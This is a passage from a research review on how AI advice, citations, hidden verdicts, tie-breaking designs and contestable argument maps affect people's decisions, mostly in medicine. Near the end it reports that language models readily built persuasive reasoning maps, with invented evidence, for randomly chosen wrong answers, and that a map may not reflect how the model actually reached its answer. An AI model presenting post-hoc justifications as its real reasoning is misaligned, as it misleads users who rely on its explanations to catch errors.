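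The comparison of physicians' resistance to wrong advice is based on only 23 and 25 decisions, so the plausible ranges are wide (17% to 53% with perceived support, 79% to 100% without). Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign support at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Although they were told to ignore whether they agreed with it, physicians already convinced by the answer may have read the passages more generously. In that case, the change of mind would explain the rating. Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show whether citations raised accuracy or lowered resistance compared with a bare answer. Some of the improvement may also have come from considering the question a second time.

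Conditions for checking were also better than in most clinics. The physicians had to judge every passage before they could continue, and the system highlighted the relevant sentences without favouring CORA's answer. Unopened links therefore can't explain their trouble with wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues recommend a further experiment that would pair both right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, and no passages.

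### The AI's source and the user's own evidence

Readers can check whether the AI has reported a source correctly by reading the passage behind the claim. This is useful because models sometimes misreport or invent sources. But the AI, or the search system that feeds it, also chose the passage. If it looks for text that matches a claim, it may well find some even if the claim is wrong, and the reader can't see the passages that the search passed over.

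A physician who looks up a different guideline avoids that selection, but this takes longer, and the two guidelines may still depend on the same research. Evidence about the patient that never entered the file is more independent still, and no citation can supply it. A guideline passage can be accurate and support a treatment that another fact about the patient rules out. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far when they reason that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers.

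Suppose the physician follows the AI's links and confirms that the lab result is abnormal and that most past patients with a similar history had the disease. Both claims are true, and together they give a 92% probability of disease. But the correct probability is 67% once the bedside observation is included, and checking the links can't reveal that difference.

Clinicians seem to know that an AI's evidence can have gaps. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study in nephrology and obstetrics, clinicians withheld trust because the model lacked information about physical signs and how patients said they felt. Their confidence in their diagnoses also rose when they could inspect the AI's evidence and found that it matched their intuition. That increase is justified only to the extent that the evidence was new to them.

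The experiments on citations have barely tested whether users check AI advice against their own evidence. Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered written questions and were told not to consult anything else, and Warren and colleagues' participants had mostly the AI's own documents to work with. A better test would give each physician a fact about the patient that the AI lacks, and make that fact decisive in some of the cases where a citation supports the AI's answer. If physicians gave up correct answers as often in those cases as in the others, the citation would be drawing their attention away from the evidence that only they have.

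## Should the AI keep its verdict to itself?

The physicians in the dermatology experiment judged each citation after seeing the AI's answer, so the answer may have influenced how they read the evidence. An AI could avoid this by supplying evidence and leaving the verdict to the user. In other designs, the AI still produces a verdict but delays it, shows it only on request, or never shows it to the person judging the case.

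### Evidence for the user's own hypotheses

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives an answer, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose to do, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller thinks most AI advice with explanations resembles Bluster. His alternative, evaluative AI, works like Prudence. The user proposes hypotheses, and the system gives evidence for and against each one without recommending any.

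Suppose a physician suspects pneumonia but the AI favours influenza. An AI like Bluster explains why influenza fits and pneumonia doesn't, and leaves out whatever supports pneumonia. An evaluative system shows the findings for and against pneumonia and then, on request, those for and against influenza. Miller expects this to stop people from fixating on the AI's answer. He also thinks it suits how experts work. According to research by Gary Klein and colleagues, experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few options and then look for evidence about each.

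A user who can ask only about their own hypotheses may never ask about the right one, so Miller allows the system to help narrow the options to a manageable set. He also limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently, have time to explore and are accountable for. At one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but a choice between hypothetical friends doesn't show which one would help people make more accurate decisions.

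### How much does each piece of evidence weigh?

An evaluative system needs a way to express how strongly each item counts for or against a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good:

weight of evidence from x for h = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

P(x | h) is the probability of seeing evidence x if hypothesis h is true, and P(x | not h) is its probability if h is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither.

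The ratio in brackets is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. If 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of patients without it have an abnormal lab result, the ratio is 4. With logarithms to base 2, each unit of weight doubles the odds, so the lab result has a weight of +2. The physician's case then becomes a sum:

| Evidence | Factor | Weight for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal lab result | 4 | +2.00 |
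| Pattern in the AI's records | 3 | +1.58 |
| Patient looks well at the bedside | 1/6 | −2.58 |
| Total | 2 | +1.00 |

Starting from even odds, a total weight of +1 gives a probability of 67%, the same result as multiplying the factors. The AI supplies the first two weights and the physician adds the third. A physician who rejects the record pattern leaves out its weight of 1.58. The weights also exclude the base rate, so the physician can't count it twice by adding them.

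Le and colleagues describe partial acceptance in similar terms. The user multiplies the weight of each piece of evidence by a number that reflects how important that evidence seems. If a system treats dense hair in a skin image as strong evidence about a lesion, a clinician who considers the hair irrelevant can multiply its weight by zero.

Simple addition is correct only if the items are independent given the hypothesis. Le and colleagues assumed this in their model of house prices, although a house's age and construction quality are probably correlated. Adding both weights may therefore count some evidence twice, which is correlation neglect within the model itself. There are also three possible price bands, so "not low" combines medium and high, and the sum is approximate even when the items are independent within each band.

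### Hiding the verdict and showing the alternatives

Le and colleagues tested this kind of advice with 302 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had low, medium or high prices, using six features such as age and location. The researchers deliberately chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. They compared three formats:

- **Recommendation:** participants saw the AI's prediction and the weights of the evidence for and against it.
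- **Hidden recommendation:** participants saw the same weights but not the prediction they referred to.
- **All hypotheses:** participants saw the weights for all three price bands but no prediction.

The table shows how often participants agreed with the AI's prediction, whether or not they saw it. The d′ values are calculated from the average rates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better.

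| Format | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | d′ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 82% | 74% | 0.28 | 0.290 |
| Hidden recommendation | 59% | 54% | 0.12 | 0.295 |
| All hypotheses | 76% | 53% | 0.61 | 0.267 |

Compared with giving the recommendation, showing evidence for all the hypotheses reduced overreliance from 74% to 53% and raised underreliance from 18% to 24%. Participants agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, but they were better at distinguishing its right predictions from its wrong ones, with d′ rising from 0.28 to 0.61. This is one of the few experiments in which a change of format seems to have improved discrimination as well as changing how often people agreed. The change didn't slow participants down, as all three groups took about 18 minutes.

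Hiding the AI's prediction probably didn't cause the improvement. When Le and colleagues hid the prediction but showed the same evidence, people agreed less with both right and wrong predictions, and d′ fell. When they kept the prediction hidden and added evidence about the other two price bands, agreement with right predictions rose by 17 points, while agreement with wrong ones hardly changed. They didn't test showing the prediction with evidence for all three bands, which might have worked just as well.

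In a smaller experiment, 95 other people explained their answers in writing. Those who saw evidence for every band used it more often than the other groups did. But everyone in that group misjudged one house, because all the evidence supported "medium" and the right answer was "high". Evidence that points strongly enough to the wrong answer can mislead people as a wrong verdict would.

The gains also came in unusually hard cases. Someone who put 50% on one price band every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25, better than any group's average. If people kept the same habits with a more accurate AI, the recommendation would produce more right answers once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. That estimate assumes that everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction chose the right band. Some probably chose the other wrong band, which would lower that threshold.

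### Judging before seeing the advice

Clinicians at a Norwegian hospital used an AI's verdict to check their own assessments after making a decision. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows the development of the system, which estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers spent 18 months trying to explain the model's inner workings in a way that satisfied clinicians, without success. A simple graph of the prediction worked better because clinicians could compare it with their own observations. One clinician described their own method as a holistic assessment that produces a "gut feeling".

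Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as support for evaluative AI, but the system still gave a risk score. Because the system was new and untested in the clinic, the team could show the score only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The study supports letting experts form a view before examining the AI's, but its evidence is about trust. It couldn't show whether comparing the two views made diagnoses more accurate, because it involved three clinicians and nine infants, and about nine in ten infants in such screening don't have cerebral palsy.

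Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos also tested judging first, as one of three cognitive forcing designs. In the other two, people had to ask for the AI's recommendation or wait 30 seconds for it. The designs reduced overreliance, but Miller reports that they made no statistically significant difference to overall performance.

Experts who judge first may stick too closely to their first answer. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who gave their own assessment first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Judging first lets people use their private evidence before the AI's verdict influences them, but it doesn't ensure that they then combine that evidence with the verdict well.

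### Keeping the person and the AI apart

In *Beyond AI advice*, Julian Berger and colleagues propose a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, so nobody has to decide whether to take the AI's advice.

The researchers tested the tree on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They combined the AI's answers with every pair of people who had judged the same case without help. The tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. Some datasets also included advice with explanations, and the tree did clearly better than that advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews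 that people could barely tell from real ones.

The tree's advantage comes from using more of the AI's correct answers. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker chose it 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers chose the right answer only 47% of the time. Tiebreakers often made the same mistake as the AI, perhaps because some cases are hard for everyone.

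These rates can be applied to the earlier example of 100 cases, in which a person and an AI are both right in 60 and disagree in 30, with the AI right in 20 of the disagreements:

- With ordinary advice, the person gets about 75 cases right (60 + 0.34 × 20 + 0.80 × 10).
- With the tree, about 79 decisions are right (60 + 0.71 × 20 + 0.47 × 10).
- The AI alone gets 80 right.

So the tree can use an AI's accuracy better than an advised person does and still not beat the AI. It also needs more labour, since the second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A fairer test would give ordinary AI advice the same extra labour, for example by asking a second advised person to review difficult cases. Berger and colleagues suggest having less experienced staff judge first and senior experts break ties, which would save the experts' time.

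The parties in the tree never exchange reasons, and this has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show directly. In the physician's case, the physician puts the probability of disease at 40% and votes against treatment, while the AI puts it at 92% and votes for treatment. A second physician who reads only the lab result puts it at 80%, above the 75% threshold, and breaks the tie in favour of treatment. The correct probability is 67%, so the patient should not be treated. The bedside observation should have decided the case, but two votes based on the file outweighed it. To avoid this error, the second physician would need to examine the patient or hear what the first one saw.

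Agreement can hide the same problem. If the first physician and the AI agree because both have read the same misleading lab result, no one else reviews the case. Keeping their judgments separate prevents them from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their evidence independent.

### Which predictions should people see?

A system could also show its predictions in some cases and hide them in others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) looks for the best way to do this. Two of the three researchers also worked on the radiology experiment. The team asked 1,501 people to judge statements taken from Wikipedia. Participants saw an AI's probability that each statement was true and could search the web for evidence. Another 2,000 people then tested arrangements that the team had designed from the first group's results.

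People gave the AI's predictions too little weight. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true below about 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy its prediction. When it said 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own research helped. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated 100% likely to be true than on one it rated 50%.

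The less confident the AI is, the more a person can contribute. The best arrangement therefore lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and gives people the rest, along with the AI's probability. The table shows how often the final answers were right in the second experiment, in which the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| AI's probability | People judge every statement | AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest |
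|---|---|---|
| Hidden from people | 68.9% | 74.7% |
| Shown to people | 72.3% | 74.9% |

Hiding the AI's probability lowered performance by about three and a half percentage points when people had to judge every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, hiding its probability in the remaining cases made almost no difference. Those probabilities were mostly near the middle of the range and gave people little information.

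The researchers tested whether a vaguer prediction would help by making people work harder. They plotted people's accuracy against the probability they saw. People were right about 73% of the time when they saw a probability of 24%, and 79% of the time when they saw 81%, but only a little over 60% of the time near the midpoint of those two figures. If the system replaced both probabilities with their average, people would do worse, because the loss of information would outweigh any extra effort. A simple three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as exact figures.

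People's main mistake was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, mainly gave too little weight to the AI's evidence. Hiding the AI's verdict can't correct overconfidence and may give people less reason to doubt themselves.

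The result also contrasts with the recommendation from the radiology experiment to hide the AI's probabilities in many cases. Part of the difference may be that the radiologists and their AI shared more evidence, since they read the same X-ray. In the fact-checking task, people's unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's after controlling for the true answer (0.13 to 0.20).

### When reasons only make the verdict more persuasive

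Another option is to keep the verdict and add a written rationale. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-purpose projects. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals for a health challenge. They worked either without AI, with only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, or with that recommendation and a written rationale.

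Evaluators made better decisions with AI advice than without it, whether or not the advice included a rationale. The rationales made them follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations. In an earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), rationales increased agreement with the AI by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria, which called for personal judgment, but made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

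The AI's own rationale may be most persuasive where the evaluator has the least to check it against. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 article from a technology consultancy, gives a later and more negative account. It reports that recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the judgments of a four-expert panel, but that adding rationales removed this benefit and led evaluators to reject more proposals that the panel wanted to advance. The two accounts differ on whether advice with rationales is better than no advice, but in neither did the rationales improve on the verdict alone.

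This experiment isn't evidence against giving reasons in general. The AI used its rationales to defend a decision it had already made, as Bluster would. Evaluators didn't see the best reasons for passing a proposal alongside the best reasons for rejecting it. Le and colleagues' results suggest that evidence about the alternatives could help, but their task had a recorded answer, while the quality of a new health project is partly a matter of opinion.

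### The case for stating the verdict

The strongest reason to show a verdict is that the AI may be much better at the task than its user. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the AI in their 2024 experiments, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. Sol classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Based on how people responded to GPT-4o, they predict that people would be right 83.0% of the time if they saw Sol's probabilities. People who saw no AI prediction were right 68.9% of the time, so hiding Sol's predictions would lower accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

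An evaluative system should lose less than that, because it would still show people the AI's evidence. But people would have to weigh that evidence nearly as well as Sol does to avoid any loss. It is reasonable to ask this of a physician who has seen something important at the bedside. It makes less sense to ask it of a user who has no private evidence and no special skill at weighing the AI's, since that user would add little by reaching the verdict independently.

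A physician who has to act within a minute may also need to know what the AI recommends before exploring the alternatives. Comparing evidence for three price bands didn't slow people down in an online task, but a real diagnosis may involve far more hypotheses and evidence. Miller restricts the approach to infrequent decisions with time to explore, which excludes many uses of AI advice.

Some users also want an answer, though not always for good reasons. In Alex Chan's 2025 experiment, described in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), participants decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. They avoided looking at the AI's rationale when it could cause them moral discomfort. A bare verdict let them benefit from the prediction without confronting how the AI had reached it, so giving such users only the verdict they ask for would protect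 their comfort more than their judgment.

Other people seem to want an adviser who challenges them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people to consider eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure each person's values and work out which option those values favoured. Participants then chose which of three AI advisers they would want to ask about a similar dilemma:

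| Adviser | Recommended the option the person's values favoured | Gave reasons based on the person's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reasons only | No | Yes | 40% |
| Shared decision and reasons | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Shared decision only | Yes | No | 29% |

For someone who cared more about friendship than achievement, the most popular adviser might recommend staying home to work, on the grounds that a lasting friendship doesn't require overextending oneself. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that still starts from what they care about. The preference was modest. Random choice would have given each adviser a third of the choices, and 60% still went to an adviser that recommended the favoured option. The researchers also inferred that option from people's values rather than asking what they would do.

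The preference faded when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. Their choices shifted towards the adviser that shared both their decision and their reasons, although no adviser was a clear favourite. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. People may welcome a recommendation they disagree with as long as they can turn it down. But all three advisers gave a verdict, so the study can't show whether people would prefer an adviser that gives none.

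## Do argument maps make advice easier to challenge?

People who reject a recommendation may disagree with only one step in the reasoning behind it. An argument map lets them point to that step by showing the claims in a diagram, with links marking which claims support or attack others. Philosophy teachers have long used these maps to train students. Computer scientists have since added numerical scores, so that changing one claim changes the conclusion's score. They have proved that a challenge never moves the score in the wrong direction, but hardly anyone has tested whether users make good challenges.

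### What a map shows that prose hides

"Socrates is mortal because he is human" leaves out a premise, "all humans are mortal". In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy draws this premise and "Socrates is human" under a single arrow because they are linked, meaning that each needs the other to support the conclusion. His students' most common mistake, which even very bright ones made surprisingly often, was to give each premise its own arrow, as if the two were independent reasons. Someone writing the argument in prose never has to show whether the premises are linked or independent.

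The students also learned a mechanical check for missing premises, which requires every meaningful term in the conclusion to appear in each separate reason for it. "The lab result is abnormal, so treat" fails the check because the reason doesn't mention treatment. The physician has to write down the missing premise, perhaps "patients with this result benefit from treatment", and can then ask whether it is true of this patient.

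### Weeks of practice with maps

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied 105 first-year students at Princeton University who took a 12-week seminar on mapping arguments from philosophy papers. The students drew maps in small groups, spent about five and a half hours a week on further exercises and received detailed feedback. They and 56 other first-year students took a logical reasoning test from the American law-school entrance exam before and after the course.

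Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others answered 0.5 more. The difference is 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). Part of this difference may reflect the seminar group's lower starting scores. After adjusting for starting scores, Cullen and colleagues estimated the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions. In a smaller comparison, a grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar scored 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students in a lecture course. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher.

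Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students to the seminar at random, but many of the comparison students had wanted a place and not got one. The comparison students didn't receive equally intensive training in analysing arguments without diagrams, so the maps, the feedback and the hours of practice could each explain the gain, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge.

Twardy's evidence is older and weaker. He was a sceptic when he took over a mapping course from its founder, partly to find out whether the founder's enthusiasm explained its results. His students gained about 0.72 standard deviations on a critical thinking test, compared with about 0.34 for a typical first year at university, but he had no control group. The size of the gain also depends on the test. Cullen and colleagues cite studies in which students took both this test and the law-school test, and gained only a third as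 much on the law-school test.

Both courses taught students to build maps, whereas an AI adviser would usually give its user a finished one. If the benefit comes from working out the structure, a user who is given the map would miss it. Untrained people may also struggle to identify how statements are linked. Participants in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) had little difficulty recognising which statements in a dialogue were related, but had more trouble marking the type of relation.

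### How a map produces a score

Quantitative bipolar argumentation calculates the strength of each argument in a map. "Bipolar" means that arguments can support or attack one another. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before counting the arguments for and against it. A rule then adjusts each score for the argument's supporters and attackers, starting at the edge of the map and working towards the conclusion.

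Most of the systems described here use a rule called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It combines the supporters' strengths by the film recommender's rule, as 1 minus the product of their shortfalls from 1, and does the same for the attackers. The difference between combined support and combined attack then moves the base score towards 1 or towards 0:

- If support is greater, score = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack).
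- If attack is greater, score = base − base × (attack − support).
- If they are equal, the score stays at the base.

Suppose the conclusion "treat" in the physician's case has a base score of 0.5. The abnormal lab result supports it with strength 0.8, and the pattern in the AI's records supports it with strength 0.5. The physician adds the bedside observation that the patient looks well as an attacker with strength 0.6. The physician then removes the lab result after learning that the laboratory mislabelled the sample.

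| Arguments in the map | Combined support | Combined attack | Score for "treat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab result, record pattern, bedside observation | 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65 |
| Record pattern, bedside observation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 |

If the system recommends treatment whenever the score is above 0.5, the advice changes from "treat" to "don't treat". The physician doesn't have to persuade the AI or guess how much the lab result contributed.

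These strengths are not probabilities, so a score of 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of such patients have the disease. Its closeness to the 67% from the odds calculation is a coincidence. The two methods give different advice before the correction, because the physician treats only when the probability of disease is above 75%, while the map recommends treatment above 0.5. The map's threshold isn't based on the harms and benefits of treatment. The scores also depend on the rule. A common alternative called quadratic energy adds strengths together instead of multiplying the shortfalls, and gives 0.66 before the correction and 0.495 after it, which is only just low enough to change the advice.

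The formalism also repeats the students' mistake about Socrates. Each support link runs from one argument to another, so a map can't show that two premises support a conclusion only together. If "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" each support the conclusion with strength 0.9, a conclusion with a base of 0.5 scores 0.995. Rejecting "Socrates is human" lowers the score only to 0.95, although the remaining premise isn't about Socrates. A designer can avoid this by writing both premises into one box, but then the user can't reject one without rejecting or weakening the other.

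### Language models that supply the arguments

People once had to build these maps by hand. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a language model builds them. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a larger version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these arguments. The model then rates how convincing each argument is, and DF-QuAD uses the ratings to calculate the claim's score. The system classifies the claim as true if the score is above 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose without testing others.

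In one example, the system wrongly rejected a true claim because the model had given a strength of 0.9 to a fallacious argument against it. Lowering that strength to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true".

Freedman and colleagues prove two properties of DF-QuAD that make such challenges predictable:

- **Changing a strength:** raising the base score of an argument that favours the claim never lowers the claim's score, and raising that of an argument against the claim never raises it.
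- **Adding an argument:** a new argument in the claim's favour never lowers its score, and a new argument against it never raises it.

An argument can favour a claim indirectly, by attacking an argument against it. Yin and colleagues prove a similar property for the weights on direct links to a conclusion, under DF-QuAD and three other rules. A chatbot offers no such guarantee, so a user who objects to one of its reasons can't be sure how its answer will change.

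The word "never" still allows a challenge to have no effect. If the AI gives the lab result a strength of 1, combined support is 1 whatever the strength of the record pattern, so the physician who rejects the record pattern sees the score stay at 0.7. Freedman and colleagues note that quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version, in which every such change has some effect. Neither version distinguishes good challenges from bad ones. The score changes in the same way whether a physician wrongly removes a sound lab result or removes one that came from a mislabelled sample.

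### Accurate or easy to challenge?

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on true-or-false claims about common misconceptions, general reasoning and medicine, with 500 claims in each set. They set the claim's own base score either to a neutral 0.5 or to the model's stated confidence in the claim. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 22 combinations of model and claim set. It also gives accuracy for GPT-4o, the largest model, which they tested only on the medical claims. Guessing would score 50%. The map figures are for the version with one argument on each side.

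| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked whether the claim is true | 67% | 85% |
| Model reasons in steps, then answers | 69% | 85% |
| Model asked only for its confidence in the claim | 66% | 82% |
| Map, claim starts at 0.5 | 61% | 74% |
| Map, claim starts at the model's confidence | 67% | 83% |

The paper describes the accuracy of its maps as comparable to step-by-step reasoning. This is fair for the maps that start from the model's confidence, but they are hardly more accurate than that confidence alone, so the arguments seem to add almost nothing to the verdict. When the maps start from a neutral position and the arguments have to decide the verdict, accuracy falls by about six percentage points on average and by nine for GPT-4o. The models tested are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may write and rate arguments better.

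The more accurate version is also harder to challenge. If the AI starts "treat" at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the physician's map gives 0.93 with all three arguments and 0.81 without the lab result, so removing the strongest reason for treatment no longer changes the advice. The starting score already favors treatment, and the map gives no reasons for it that the physician could examine. The score may also be based partly on the lab result, which the map then counts again as support for treatment. A neutral starting score avoids both problems but makes the advice less accurate.

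The other strengths are also the model's opinions. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared simply asking a model to rate each argument with three more elaborate methods, which estimate confidence from how much the model's answers vary when it repeats a task. Simply asking was the most accurate method in 25 of 36 combinations of model, claims and settings, and not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. Zhou and colleagues used fairly small models and ran each test once. They also judged the strengths only by whether the final verdict was right. The study therefore can't show whether a particular argument deserved 0.8 or 0.6, and a physician who wants to correct a strength has no agreed standard for choosing a new value.

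*ARGORA* (2026) describes a system that averages three ratings of each argument, for relevance, evidence and logic. The system doesn't allow scores of exactly 0 or 1, because extreme scores can make the result insensitive to the other arguments. This reduces the risk that a challenge will have no effect, but the ratings still come from a language model.

### Correcting one case or every later case

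*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026), presented in February 2026, turns the method into a web application. Users can move a slider to change the strength of an argument, add supporting or attacking arguments, or type new information into a chat for the system to place in the map. They can also upload documents for the AI to draw on. The app limits the AI's maps to two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users, but at the widest setting a map can still contain 73 boxes. The paper demonstrates the software and reports no tests with users.

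A correction in this application changes only the map in front of the user, so the AI may repeat the mistake with the next patient. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, March 2026) proposes a system called ArgEval, whose corrections carry over to later patients. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds one general map for each treatment, in which every argument has a condition, such as "applies to patients over 70". For each patient, the system removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and calculates a score from the rest. If a clinician changes an argument in the general map, the change applies to every later patient who meets that argument's condition.

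The researchers tested ArgEval on nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using descriptions of 360 invented patients. They counted a score as correct if it fell in a broad range that matched rules reviewed by a cancer specialist. With one language model, ArgEval got between 44% and 85% of scores right depending on the settings, while asking the same model directly got 88% right. With another model, the best version of ArgEval got 88% right and asking directly got 86%.

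Dejl and colleagues then corrected a mediocre version of the system using a single patient. They adjusted the strengths of arguments about one course of radiotherapy and clarified two definitions that the system had misapplied when deciding about surgery. The share of correct scores across all 360 patients rose from 80% to 88%, which only matched the model used directly. Good corrections based on one patient can therefore improve scores for many others, but a clinician's mistaken correction could affect just as many. The researchers made the changes themselves, knowing the right answers, and the invented patients differed in only five characteristics.

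Private evidence usually calls for the narrower kind of correction. A mislabelled sample or a bedside observation concerns one patient and shouldn't change the advice for others. But if a physician discovers that the AI's records come from a hospital with much older patients, that affects everyone for whom the AI uses those records. A system that accepts both kinds of challenge has to ask physicians which kind they are making. Dejl and colleagues let users correct both the facts about a patient and the general map, but they haven't tested whether clinicians would choose correctly.

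### Do people catch more errors with a map?

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment on reading argument maps. Each of the 204 participants answered 15 questions, either logic puzzles in words or puzzles about visual patterns. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's reasoning without a separate recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Half saw the reasoning as a map whose branches they could open and close, and half saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. The reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of the 15 questions.

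The table shows, in percentage points, how the map changed people's behaviour compared with the text. Differences marked "unclear" could be due to chance, and their sizes come from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

| Effect of the map | Puzzles in words | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning | −14 | +11 (unclear) |
| Rejected right reasoning | +3 (unclear) | +19 |
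| Overruled an AI error and found the right answer | +13 | −23 |
| Responded appropriately overall | +3 (unclear) | −17 |

On verbal puzzles, people with the map followed the AI's errors much less often and rejected its correct reasoning only slightly more often, if at all. The map therefore seems to have helped them tell right reasoning from wrong, not just made them agree less. The benefit came from the hard questions, where people with the map followed wrong reasoning 20 percentage points less often; on easy questions, the map made no clear difference. The overall gain is small because the AI was right on two-thirds of the questions, which left fewer errors to catch. If the estimated increase in rejecting correct reasoning is real, the map would lower the overall score once the AI was right more than about 85% of the time.

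On visual puzzles, the map did harm at both levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues argue that links between statements suit a chain of logical steps, but that people need to look at the picture to check a claim about a pattern. People also spent less time on each visual puzzle with the map (28 seconds versus 37), perhaps because it gave them a false sense of understanding. A map of the reasons for a diagnosis might therefore help a physician follow the inference from a lab result, but not help a radiologist decide whether a shadow on an X-ray is really there.

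With both kinds of puzzle, people preferred the format that worked less well for them. They found the map less satisfying, harder to use and more demanding than the text with verbal puzzles. With visual puzzles, they found it more engaging and more helpful, though also more demanding. With verbal puzzles, the reduction in overreliance also seemed to come mainly from people who enjoy effortful thinking, as with the cognitive forcing designs. Wang and colleagues found no reliable difference between the formats among the other participants.

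Participants could open and close branches but couldn't edit the map, so the experiment tested whether a map helps people find errors, not whether it helps them correct the advice. The puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, so participants didn't need any evidence of their own.

### Does the map contain the real reasons?

A map of an AI's reasoning can look complete without showing what produced the answer. Wang and colleagues' system gives a model a question and an answer and asks it to build a map from one to the other. To check the quality of these maps, they had the model justify both right answers and randomly chosen wrong ones. Half of the maps for wrong answers contained a false conclusion drawn from valid evidence, and 43% contained false or invented evidence. A reader could catch such flaws, but a model that can build a map for a randomly chosen answer can also build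 one for an answer it reached in a way the map doesn't show. Removing a claim from that map wouldn't necessarily change the model's recommendation.

Argumentative language models avoid this problem because the system calculates its verdict from the map. Anyone who has the argument strengths and the calculation rule can reproduce the verdict. But the map doesn't show why the model rated one argument 0.9 or failed to write another. If the model omits a drug allergy, the verdict will still follow from the map, but it won't take the allergy into account.

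Users may not find the calculation natural either. *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) tested how well six formal rules predicted which arguments people accept, and two did better than the rest. The rules accept or reject arguments without giving them numerical strengths, so the study is only indirect evidence about scores such as 0.65.

### Will people edit the map, and how?

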